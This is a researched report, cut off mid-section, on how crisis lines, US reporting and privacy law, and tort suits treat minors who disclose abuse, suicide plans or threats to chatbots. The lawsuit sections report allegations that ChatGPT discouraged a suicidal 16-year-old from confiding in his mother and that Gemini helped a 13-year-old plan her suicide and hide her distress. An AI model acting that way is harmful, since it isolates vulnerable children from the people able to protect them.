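Trans Lifeline argues that sending emergency services to a caller can put them in danger. Police officers may use force, a hospital may send a bill the caller cannot pay, and a family may discover that a young person is trans and throw them out. Trans Lifeline also says that callers hide suicidal thoughts when they fear a dispatch, so counsellors cannot help with them. Its *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to all interventions without consent.

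#### Evidence that fear keeps people away

Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring the police and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. The poll did not measure how many people in a crisis had decided against calling.

Trans Lifeline's evidence is a 2015 survey of about 800 trans people. About 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and over half of those said they felt unsafe doing so. About a quarter of all respondents reported contact with police or emergency staff because of a crisis call. If they had all made those calls themselves, they would be most of the 30% who had ever called a hotline, which is very hard to reconcile with a dispatch rate near 2%. Perhaps other people made many of the calls, or the survey attracted people with bad experiences.

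*Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (2026) reports on interviews with 39 people in Oregon aged 18 to 25 who had experienced suicidal thoughts, 26 of whom had used a crisis text service. Anonymity attracted them, and some recalled texting as teenagers because their parents would have overheard a call. They also feared that disclosing suicidal thoughts could lead to their parents finding out, a forced hospital stay or a police visit, and some appeared to adjust how much they disclosed as a result. The interviews show how a dispatch policy can affect even people who are never visited, but the sample was small and 85% LGBTQ+, so it cannot show how common such caution is.

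#### Evidence from people who received a dispatch

The most direct accounts come from adults. *Ambivalence About Receiving an Emergency Dispatch Following Crisis Line Contact* (2025) reports interviews with 40 veterans to whom the Veterans Crisis Line had sent emergency help. The veterans thought the line's help may have saved their lives, but they described some police involvement as hostile and said it might stop them from contacting the line again. *Collaboration and consent in decisions to initiate emergency dispatches for suicide risk* (Denneson, Tompkins and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 40 veterans and 35 of the line's staff. Many veterans had called for emotional support and were surprised when the counsellor assessed their suicide risk and sent someone. A teenager might well be more surprised and would have less say in what happened next.

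#### Evidence on deaths

Shastri (2026), in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, reports nearly 4,400 fewer suicides among teenagers and young adults than projected over two and a half years. KFF reports about 11% fewer than expected among people aged 15 to 34. Other crisis services were expanding over the same period, so 988 may not account for the whole difference. The result also covers the whole service, so it cannot separate the effect of dispatches from that of ordinary conversations.

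#### How each side answers the other

Defenders of the 988 policy say that dispatch without consent is rare and a last resort, so better information should reduce callers' fear of it. Critics doubt that the policy has changed enough to earn callers' trust. After a 2022 revision, former crisis line director Jess Stohlmann-Rainey told Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, that the new policy was "not that different" in practice. A low rate also does little to reassure callers who cannot tell in advance whether it will happen to them.

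The case for dispatch is strongest when an attempt is already in progress, and weaker when the counsellor has to predict one. Drapeau acknowledges that counsellors may judge the same situation differently, and quotes Simon's (2006) warning that the word "imminence" creates "a spell of certitude where none exists". Neither side can count how many people would have called a line that promised never to send anyone, or how many of them would have lived.

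### The three disclosures on a crisis line

The policies agree most about the 16-year-old and least about the other two:

| Line | 14-year-old beaten by his stepfather | 15-year-old who plans to die tonight | 16-year-old threatening a named classmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 988 | Reports if state law requires it | Tries to agree a safety plan, then sends help without consent if that fails | Contacts emergency services if the danger is imminent and no safer plan is possible |
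| Crisis Text Line | Reports if state law requires it | Much the same as 988 | May contact emergency services to prevent death or serious injury |
| The Trevor Project | May report to the state | Alerts the authorities if she also has a plan and the means | May alert whoever could prevent it |
| Childline | Usually keeps his confidence unless his life is in danger | Seeks help, after talking to her about it if possible | May tell the police |
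| Trans Lifeline | Reports if state law requires it | Calls nobody unless she asks | Calls the authorities if the threat is credible |

On an American line, the 14-year-old has some control over what happens, because he can withhold identifying details. Childline gives him more control, because he could talk for weeks about whether to tell a teacher, though he might go on being beaten in the meantime. If he mentioned that his stepfather also hits his three-year-old sister, the counsellor might have to tell someone, because his sister is too young to seek help herself.

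Before deciding whether to send the police, a 988 counsellor would ask the 15-year-old who said "tonight" whether she had already done anything to harm herself, whether she had the means to act on her plan and who else was at home. If she agreed to wake her mother and stay with her, that could be enough to avoid a dispatch. If she refused every suggestion or stopped replying while still at imminent risk, the counsellor would have to request one, perhaps with only a phone number to go on.

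In the 16-year-old's case, the counsellor would probably call the police and leave them to find the classmate, perhaps by tracing the phone number of the boy who made the threat.

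## Do existing statutes require or allow a chatbot company to report?

Apart from the new state chatbot laws, no American statute clearly requires a chatbot company to report any of the three disclosures. Federal law does require online services to report certain sexual crimes against children once they know about them. Another federal law allows but does not require them to tell the authorities about a life-threatening emergency. State child abuse laws could apply to some of the people who work for a chatbot company, even where they do not apply to the company.

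### Why state reporting laws miss the company

Most states list mandated reporters by occupation, and the duty assumes a human being. In California, according to CHILD USA's *California Mandatory Reporting Laws*, the duty falls on a listed person who, in a professional capacity or within the scope of employment, "has knowledge of or observes a child" whom they know or reasonably suspect to be a victim. A language model has no profession or employer, and its maker is not a teacher or therapist, even if a user treats the chatbot as one.

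A few entries do concern ordinary businesses. California's list, as the Children's Bureau summarises it, includes human resources staff at businesses that employ minors. It also includes adults who supervise minors at work, though these supervisors have to report only sexual abuse. Both entries protect a company's young employees but not its young customers.

The entry closest to the technology industry covers commercial computer technicians, whom the California Legislature's *AB1817* added in 2012. The California Penal Code defines them as people who work for a company that repairs, installs or otherwise services computers for a fee. The act gave them the duty film processors already had, to report pictures of children under 16 in sexual conduct. That duty would not cover a written message about a beating, even if a court stretched "technician" to include somebody who maintains a chatbot.

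The same entry directly addresses online companies, in wording that the California Legislature reproduced in a 2019 bill. An employer that offers the public an "electronic communications service" or a "remote computing service" counts as complying with the state's reporting law if it complies with the federal duty to report sexual exploitation. The two terms come from a 1986 federal privacy law and roughly mean services for sending messages and services for storing or processing customers' data. A chatbot company in either category could argue that California law requires nothing more. But the provision refers only to the employer, so it may not excuse an employee who is personally a mandated reporter.

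### Employees and schools that the laws could reach

California's list of mandated reporters does not include content reviewers. A reviewer who reads the 14-year-old's account therefore has no state duty to report it, unless they also belong to a listed profession.

A licensed psychologist on the company's staff does belong to a profession that must report. If her job is to review flagged chats, she learns about the beating within the scope of her employment, and the wording seems to cover her even though the boy is not her patient. If she only helps to design the chatbot's replies and never sees a real conversation, she has nothing to report. The case is harder if she checks the quality of replies in chats from which the company has removed the names, because she may well suspect abuse but be unable to identify the child.

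Job titles matter much less in the 17 states where everybody must report. A reviewer in Texas who reads the boy's account seems to have the same duty as any other Texan who learns that a child is being hurt. A prosecutor might also argue that the company itself must report, since statutes often define "person" to include corporations. But it is unclear whether Texas law would apply if the boy lived in Ohio, or whether any state could enforce its law against a reviewer who works for a contractor overseas.

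A school that supplies a chatbot is in a different position because its staff are already mandated reporters. If the software alerts a counsellor to the 14-year-old's message, the counsellor has learned about it at work and must report it as if the boy had said it aloud. If nobody opens the alert, it is hard to argue that any employee knew or suspected anything. California's list of mandated reporters includes some school contractors, so it might also cover a reviewer at the company that sold the software.

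### The federal duty to report sexual exploitation

The one general federal reporting duty for online services is section 2258A of the federal criminal code, which the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* sets out in full. Reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit, runs. The process has three steps:

1. The company obtains "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent violation of one of the listed federal crimes.
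2. It reports those facts to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible and gives its own contact details. It may decide for itself whether to include anything more, such as the user's email address, IP address or full conversation.
3. NCMEC reviews the report and makes it available to law enforcement. Under a December 2025 amendment to the U.S. Code, it must also pass on any supplemental data that came with the report.

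Until 2024, all the listed crimes involved child sexual abuse material, which the statute calls child pornography. The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act, added child sex trafficking and the enticement of a minor into sexual activity. It also required companies to preserve reported material for longer, and raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for services with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for smaller ones. The fines apply only to a company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report.

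Chatbot companies, like teachers, face less legal risk if they report than if they don't. A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code protects companies from civil claims and criminal charges over their reports, except in cases such as intentional or reckless misconduct.

Section 2258A does not require a company to monitor users, read their messages or search for any of these crimes. A company must report the crimes it finds, but it does not break this law by never looking at its users' chats. It is less clear whether a company has actual knowledge of a crime when its classifier has flagged a chat that no employee has read. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that people review what the software flags before anyone files a report. That should reduce mistaken reports, but the company may not have actual knowledge until a reviewer reads the chat.

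#### Does a child's typed account trigger it?

The answer depends on which crime the child describes:

| What the child types | Must the company report it to the CyberTipline? |
|---|---|
| A stepfather beats him | No, because physical abuse is not a listed crime |
| A relative sexually abuses her at home, with no images | Probably not, unless the relative used a phone or the internet to persuade or coerce her |
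| A relative has taken sexual images of her | Yes, if the account makes the crime apparent |
| An adult is pressing her online to meet for sex | Yes, since 2024 |
| Somebody is selling her for sex | Yes, since 2024 |
| She will end her life tonight | No |
| He will attack a classmate | No |

The second row shows the most surprising gap. A teacher who heard that account would have to report it at once, but section 2258A ties reporting to federal crimes, and sexual abuse inside a home usually falls under state law.

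If the crime is on the statute's list, the child's words could be enough for a report, because the standard is "facts or circumstances" and no image is required for enticement or trafficking. One vague sentence might not make a crime apparent, but a chatbot's follow-up questions could change that. NCMEC's *Guidelines on Identifiers of Online Enticement and Child Sex Trafficking* (2024), issued under the REPORT Act, gives companies signs to look for. OpenAI advises companies to include enough of the surrounding chat in such reports to make the meaning clear, since isolated excerpts are often of little use to investigators.

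A CyberTipline report also goes to different recipients than a teacher's report does. NCMEC may share it with law enforcement and, in limited circumstances, with online services or in response to legal process. The permitted recipients do not include child protective services, so the agency best placed to check on the child at home would probably have to learn of the report from the police.

### Telling the authorities in an emergency

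The Stored Communications Act, part of the 1986 privacy law, generally bars the services it covers from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. The emergency exception in section 2702 of the U.S. Code lets a service disclose them if all of these conditions hold:

- The service believes, in good faith, that there is an emergency.
- The emergency involves danger of death or serious physical injury to any person.
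- The danger requires disclosure without delay.
- The communications relate to the emergency.
- The recipient is a governmental entity.

"Any person" includes the user, so the exception covers the 15-year-old who plans to die tonight. It also covers the 16-year-old if he seems likely to attack soon. The 14-year-old's case is less certain. If he writes that his stepfather broke his arm last week and will be home in an hour, the company could reasonably believe that the boy is in danger of serious injury. If he describes being hit occasionally over several years, a teacher would have reasonable suspicion and would have to report it, but the company might not be able to treat it as an emergency.

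The exception allows disclosure to the police and county child protection agencies, but not to a parent, a private crisis line or the threatened classmate. To share the contents of a chat with any of these last three, a company covered by the Act would need another exception, most obviously the user's consent. It could ask for consent in its terms of service or when a teenager links an account to a parent's, but a 14-year-old's click may not amount to lawful consent.

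The exception does not require a company to report, so a company that reads the 15-year-old's message and does nothing has not violated the Act. In the Tumbler Ridge case, according to Lior, OpenAI's threshold for alerting the authorities was evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others, and the attacker's chats did not meet it. The American exception has a similar threshold but is not limited to harm to others.

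The psychologist on a company's staff could face conflicting laws. California law might require her to report the 14-year-old's account immediately, while the Stored Communications Act has no exception for state child abuse reports. Another of the Act's exceptions lets a service give law enforcement a message that it obtained inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime, but a company that runs a classifier to find such messages would struggle to argue that it obtained them inadvertently. Federal law ordinarily prevails over a conflicting state law, but the psychologist might not want to rely on that when she could face a jail sentence in California for failing to report.

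### Does the Act cover chatbot conversations?

Congress wrote the Act for email and early data storage. It probably applies to chatbots too, but this is unsettled. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that both prompts and replies are "contents" of electronic communications. For over 20 years, courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. A message to a chatbot travels in much the same way. A panel described by the law firm Perkins Coie also thought the Act probably covers many chatbots.

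Federal investigators seem to agree. Pfefferkorn points to a warrant for ChatGPT data whose supporting affidavit cited the Act, but concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a standard form.

The main reason for doubt is *Snap v. Superior Court*, a 2024 ruling in which the California Court of Appeal decided that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act's restrictions because they could access and use customers' information for their own business purposes. A chatbot company that trains its models on conversations looks rather similar. The digital rights group EFF has asked the California Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, arguing that people can reasonably expect privacy from outsiders even when the service can access their messages.

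A company could also argue that it is the intended recipient of what users type to its chatbot. The Act lets an intended recipient consent to disclosure, so the company could then consent to its own disclosures. A court might reject this argument, partly because it would leave users with very little protection.

If the Act did not apply, a company could tell a parent, a school or the threatened classmate without first finding an emergency, subject to its own promises and other privacy laws, but it would still have no duty to do so. The ruling could also weaken the existing duty to report to the CyberTipline under section 2258A, because that section applies to the same two categories of service, as Tech Policy Press' *REPORT Act* notes. A company in neither category could argue that the section does not bind it.

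### Why a duty to search is legally risky

Congress could try to close these gaps by ordering chatbot companies to scan every conversation for signs of danger. The obstacle is the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government and usually requires a warrant. It does not restrict a private company that chooses to search its own service and gives the police what it finds. But if the government compels the search, a court may treat the company as a government agent, and no company could get a warrant for every child who uses its chatbot.

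The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), where federal rules required private railways to test workers for drugs after serious accidents. The court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to those tests. It also applied to tests that the rules only authorised, because the government had strongly encouraged them.

The absence of a duty to search in section 2258A therefore matters to prosecutors as well as users. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court ruled that Google had not acted as a government agent when it scanned for known child abuse images. The law required Google to report the images it knew about, but did not require it to search for them.

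A compelled search could be constitutional. The court upheld the warrantless railway tests because their main purpose was safety. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), it rejected a public hospital's drug tests of pregnant patients, which the hospital and the police had designed to produce evidence. A law requiring companies to search for suicidal teenagers and send them help might therefore be easier to defend in court than one requiring them to report every threat to the police.

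Fourth Amendment rights belong to the person whose privacy the government invaded. In a prosecution, the 16-year-old could therefore ask a court to exclude his own chats from evidence, but the stepfather generally could not object to a search of the 14-year-old's account.

All this assumes that reading the chats would count as a search. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as their bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), published in May, found no federal decision on whether the doctrine applies to chatbot histories. In June, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone location records, even when a technology company holds them, according to WilmerHale's *The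 Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). A child's confidences are arguably more revealing than a location, but the Court's earlier reasoning on phone location relied partly on phones recording it automatically, whereas a child chooses to type each message.

The Fourth Amendment can also limit what the police do with a voluntary report. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's files to known abuse images, but no employee had opened those files. A federal appeals court ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to view them. By the same reasoning, the police might need a warrant to read a chat that only a classifier had processed, unless an emergency was urgent enough to justify reading it without one.

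Lawmakers could avoid most of the government-agent problem by requiring companies to report only what their employees have already read. A company could then reduce its obligations by reading less. Lior sees a danger that a broad duty to warn could lead companies either to read less or to watch their users more closely, but expects courts to reject wilful blindness now that the risk of serious harm is so well known.

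## Can a chatbot company be sued for failing to warn?

Anyone can sue a chatbot company that stayed silent about a user who was dangerous or in danger, and dozens of families have. But no American court appears to have ruled that such a company must tell the police, a parent or anyone else. The suits rely on tort law, the rules on when one party must compensate another for harm. Judges made most of those rules long before people confided in chatbots.

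### When silence can be negligent

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm as a result. Suits over a failure to warn often fail because the defendant owed no duty. American law has no general duty to rescue, so a stranger who watches a child drown in shallow water is usually not liable. Likewise, a company doesn't owe a duty just because it knows a user is in danger, so the plaintiff must show that an exception applies.

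#### Special relationships

One exception, the basis of *Tarasoff*, covers special relationships such as those between therapist and patient or school and pupil. The California Supreme Court described their common features in *Regents v. Superior Court* (2018), when it ruled that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. One party depends on the other for protection, and the second party has some control over the danger. The relationship also has limits. For example, a university owes this duty to its students but not to the public.

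A 15-year-old who confides in a chatbot every night depends on it in an everyday sense, and the company can suspend her account or alert a linked parent. But it cannot keep her in a room until help comes, and a relationship that the company has with over a billion users is hard to call limited.

Two earlier cases favour the companies. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. California's Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to refer suicidal people to professionals, partly because such a duty might discourage them from counselling anyone. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a social website owed no duty to a user who died from drugs he bought from someone he met there. But both men were adults, and a court might expect more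 of a company that knows it is dealing with a child.

#### Duties a company takes on

A company can also acquire a duty by undertaking to protect people. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, anyone who takes on a service they should recognise as necessary for someone's safety must perform it with reasonable care. They can be liable if their carelessness increases the danger, or if someone is harmed by relying on them.

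Reliance is easiest to show when a particular family knew of the promise. Suppose the 15-year-old's mother turns on parent alerts and stops checking her daughter's phone because she expects the company to tell her about an emergency. If the company then carelessly fails to send an alert, she has a fair argument that its promise left her daughter less protected. The 16-year-old's classmate has a weaker argument, because his family may never have heard of the company's safety measures. This exception also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

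#### Warning about a product or about a person

"Failure to warn" has two meanings in these suits. One comes from product liability law, under which a manufacturer must warn users about dangers it knows or should know about, such as a medicine's side effects. A chatbot company might have to tell parents that long conversations can deepen a teenager's suicidal thoughts. It could give every family that warning in advance, without reading any child's chats.

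Unlike a product warning, a warning about a person depends on what one user has disclosed and must reach someone who can step in. A family could therefore win a large verdict for failure to warn about a product, and companies would still have no duty to report another child's disclosure.

### Tumbler Ridge

The clearest test of a duty to warn about a person is the litigation over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because OpenAI's employees had reviewed the attacker's account. Jesse Van Rootselaar was 17 at the time of that review and turned 18 in August 2025, six months before the attack. The sequence, as McIntyre describes it in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026) and Weichel in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026), mixes undisputed facts with allegations:

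| When | Her age | What happened | Is it disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 17 | OpenAI's software flagged her chats about gun violence, employees reviewed them, and the company banned her account | No |
| June 2025 | 17 | Reviewers thought the threat credible and recommended telling the Canadian police, but the company's leaders refused | The plaintiffs allege this, and no court has made a finding |
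| June 2025 | 17 | OpenAI decided that the threat did not meet its threshold for a police referral, and told nobody | The silence is undisputed, but the plaintiffs call it negligent |
| After the ban | 17 or 18 | She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT | No |
| 10 February 2026 | 18 | She killed her mother and half-brother at home, then six people at a school, then herself | No |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. His apology is not an admission that the law required the company to alert them.

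#### The suits

According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), families filed seven suits against OpenAI in a federal court in California in April 2026, and thirty more followed on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province and the local school board filed their own suit on 21 September. By mid-November there were 41 suits.

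British Columbia wants OpenAI to pay public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school. Its first claim is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police. A separate claim is that OpenAI failed to warn users and the public about ChatGPT's risks. The province also argues that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly. For that claim, the province may have to show that the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI. Another claim, negligent entrustment, resembles a suit against someone who lends a car to a driver they know is dangerous. OpenAI allegedly let a user it had banned for violent content use ChatGPT again.

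The province argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, could have prevented the attack. To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that a call would probably have changed what happened. The police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health, and had once seized guns there. The guns' lawful owner got them back, reportedly about a month before the shooting. A report from OpenAI might have persuaded the authorities to keep them. OpenAI could reply that officers who had met her, and knew far more about her than its reviewers, had not foreseen the attack either.

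#### OpenAI's defence

In September, OpenAI argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because they concerned the province's police, mental health care, gun laws and schools. The families replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was in California. They added that some of them could recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's wrongful death rules.

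On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. They argued that they had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had relied on *Tarasoff*, arguing that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law.

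Sharma wrote in September that no court had applied a duty like *Tarasoff*'s to an AI company. A ruling on 3 December did not change that, because it concerned only whether Van Rootselaar's chat logs should stay secret. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered OpenAI to release the logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

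Two of the judge's remarks still bear on minors' disclosures. She called ChatGPT's responses to someone who "identified herself as a minor" a central issue in the cases. If she is right, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI had notice of a child with mental health problems, regardless of the age in its records. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. That finding makes it harder for a company to claim that the Act stopped it from warning a parent or a school, though it doesn't settle the question for other courts.

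OpenAI is using a similar defence in Florida, where a widow is suing over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim that it could not have known is less convincing in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where employees had looked at the account and the company had considered calling the police.

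### Suits over suicidal users

In the cases closest to the 15-year-old's, families have mostly sued over what the chatbot told the child. They usually cite the company's failure to alert anyone as further evidence that the product was unsafe.

#### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that he had told a chatbot about his suicidal thoughts, and she has said that the service had no way to notify an adult. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn about the product, negligence and wrongful death.

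Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, relied mainly on the First Amendment when it asked the court to dismiss the case. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. Under Florida law, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others can owe them a duty of care, and she accepted that releasing the app could have created such a risk. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

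Her ruling is an advance for families, but it concerns a company's duty to take care over the product it releases. She did not decide that the company had to contact Sewell's mother. The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms, so no appeal will clarify the point.

#### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court that August. They allege that ChatGPT advised him against opening up to his mother, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. They also allege that the company never ended a conversation or alerted anyone.

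If these numbers are right, the software detected the danger many times. They don't establish that any employee knew of it, which separates the case from Tumbler Ridge. The Raines could argue that a company whose classifier is over 90% confident should have had a person check. The negligent act would then be the failure to review, and the Raines would not have to prove what a reviewer would have concluded.

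Like Garcia, the Raines claim the product was defective and its maker failed to warn about it. They also want a court order requiring OpenAI to notify parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies causing Adam's death. It answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal for years before using it, and that he had broken its terms of use. The parents' request is the most direct attempt to get a court to create a duty to alert someone about a child, but no court appears to have ruled on it by December 2026.

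#### *Emma v. Google*

A newer suit concerns a 13-year-old girl who used Google's Gemini on a school Chromebook. Her lawyers, in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), allege that the chatbot diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. She was exchanging thousands of messages a month by March 2026, and her lawyers say neither her parents nor her school received an alert. The claims, filed on 4 November 2026, include negligence, failure to warn and a breach of California's new companion chatbot law.

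The school makes this case unusual. It already has a special relationship with its pupils, and its staff would have had to respond if they had known. An alert from Google would therefore have reached adults who had a duty to help her and the means to do it. Neither Google's evidence nor her lawyers' evidence has been tested in court yet.

#### *Gavalas v. Google*, an adult comparison

Jonathan Gavalas's father sued Google in March 2026 for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Lior thinks the most notable allegation is that Google never restricted Jonathan's account despite 38 flags, even after he reportedly uploaded photographs of knives and a video of himself crying. Google has said publicly that Gemini told Jonathan it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline.

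If Google had wanted to alert someone, it would have had to decide whom to contact. A company usually doesn't have contact details for an adult user's relatives, and the user may not want them involved. Lior suggests that users could name an emergency contact in advance. For a child, a parent is normally the obvious choice, so a court could recognise a duty to alert someone about minors without recognising one for adults. No court appears to have ruled on Google's duty to Gavalas.

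### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. Social media companies have used it to defeat many suits over their users' posts. OpenAI invoked it in *Raine*, but Character Technologies did not rely on it in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*. Section 230 fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model generates the replies.

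The law is even less likely to block a claim that a company should have warned someone. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that the owner of a networking site for models knew that two men were using it to find victims and did not warn her. A federal appeals court let her claim proceed because a warning would not have required the site to remove or edit anyone's posts. Calling the police about a user wouldn't require that either. But the decision only removed an immunity, and a plaintiff must still show that the company had a duty to warn.

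Section 230 also doesn't always protect a company that breaks its promises. *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024) involved an anonymous messaging app whose users bullied teenagers, including a 16-year-old who then killed himself. The Ninth Circuit rejected the families' product liability claims but let them sue over the company's broken promise to unmask bullies. A company that advertises parent alerts could face a similar claim if it failed to send them.

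OpenAI argues that conversations with its chatbot deserve the same free speech protection as books and video games. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the output of the chatbot in that case as speech. The widow in the Florida State case argues that the First Amendment cannot protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

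The free-speech defence matters most when a family blames a death on what the chatbot wrote. If a 16-year-old typed a threat against a classmate and the chatbot answered impeccably, the classmate's family could still complain that an employee read the threat and called nobody. Even a judge who accepted that chatbot replies are protected speech would have to decide whether the company should have called someone.

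### Could courts extend *Tarasoff*?

Lior argues that a chatbot company could be sued for failing to warn. In her view, *Tarasoff* shows how courts can create duties for people who have special knowledge of a danger and some responsibility for the person who poses it. Chatbot companies increasingly have such knowledge, and their relationships with users could be the next to carry a duty. She also argues that companies' weaker confidentiality rules support a duty.

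She also thinks negligence suits would be more practical than product liability suits, which require courts to decide whether a chatbot is a product and whether it was defective. That is hard when even its developers cannot fully explain its replies. In a negligence suit, the court would decide whether the company acted reasonably once it had enough warning signs. Reasonable steps might include restricting the account, contacting someone the user had named or, in extreme cases, telling the police. She would start with a narrow duty that begins only once people have reviewed a flagged chat, which would cover the Tumbler Ridge case.

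#### No clinical relationship

OpenAI's point about licences is a good answer to claims based on California's 1985 statute, which covers only psychotherapists, but a weaker one to claims based on *Tarasoff* itself. The court decided that case before the statute existed, using general rules about special relationships. The statute limits therapists' liability but does not rule out a duty for others.

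Extending *Tarasoff* would still be a large step. A therapist agrees to treat a particular patient, assesses them in person and can often have them admitted to a hospital, whereas a chatbot company agrees to supply software and usually learns about a dangerous user from an automatic flag. *Nally* also poses a problem for Lior, because the pastors knew the young man personally and had chosen to counsel him, and the court still refused to impose a duty. It would also be odd if a software company, not protected by the statute's limits, owed the public more than a psychiatrist does.

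#### No identified victim

The 16-year-old names his classmate, but many people who make threats don't name a target. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the parents of a murdered boy argued that the county should have warned the police and local families. California's Supreme Court rejected both arguments because the offender had not threatened an identifiable child. OpenAI can likewise argue that Van Rootselaar did not threaten an identifiable person, unless the chats due for release on 8 December show that she named a target.

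The plaintiffs could try to distinguish *Thompson*. The court in that case doubted that vague warnings to a whole neighbourhood would protect anyone, whereas OpenAI could have given the police a transcript and an account to trace. The plaintiffs might also argue for the approach of Washington's Supreme Court, which protects foreseeable victims whom nobody has named, but a California judge would have to follow *Thompson* where it applies.

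#### Unreliable prediction

Lior accepts that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and that content reviewers may lack their expertise. A reviewer usually cannot question the user or call the next day to see whether the danger has passed.

The *Tarasoff* majority avoided much of this problem because the clinicians had already concluded that Poddar was dangerous. If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs prove that two reviewers called the threat credible, they can make the same argument. OpenAI could reply that the company as a whole reached a different judgement, and a jury might then have to decide whether that judgement was reasonable. A verdict based on the reviewers' recommendation could also discourage other companies from letting reviewers make recommendations.

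#### Suicide and abuse

Lior would consider extending the duty to self-harm, with warnings to the authorities or a family member depending on the user's age. California's courts refused in *Bellah* to make a psychiatrist warn an adult patient's relatives about the risk of suicide, so they may be reluctant to impose a greater duty on a software company. The 15-year-old's parents have a better analogy in Maryland's ruling in *Eisel*, because alerting a parent who has already linked an account would be even less of a burden than a counsellor's telephone call.

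None of this would do much for the 14-year-old, who is in danger from his stepfather. California's Supreme Court ruled in *Landeros v. Flood* (1976) that an abused child could sue a doctor who failed to recognise and report the abuse. But that claim drew on the law that made the doctor a mandated reporter, so the boy could not use it against a chatbot company unless a legislature made the company a mandated reporter too.

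## What do chatbot companies do when a minor discloses danger?

OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of what it does when a teenager tells ChatGPT about suicide or violence. In either case it may alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's, and it may call the police about a threat to someone else. The account does not cover a child who says someone at home is hurting them.

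### A suicidal message on ChatGPT

Suppose the 15-year-old tells ChatGPT that she means to end her life tonight. OpenAI's response depends partly on whether it knows she is a teenager. ChatGPT's minimum age is 13, according to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The Youth AI Safety Institute describes ChatGPT for Teens, the version for 13- to 17-year-olds, as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it believes belong to teenagers. ChatGPT for Teens is not a separate app or model.

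In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI committed to treating users as under 18 when it cannot tell their age. An adult mistakenly placed in the teenage version can confirm their age through an outside verification company. The opposite mistake matters more here, because if OpenAI's system wrongly classified the girl as 18, it would remove any link to a parent's account and stop the alerts, although it would notify both her and the parent of the change.

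#### The reply
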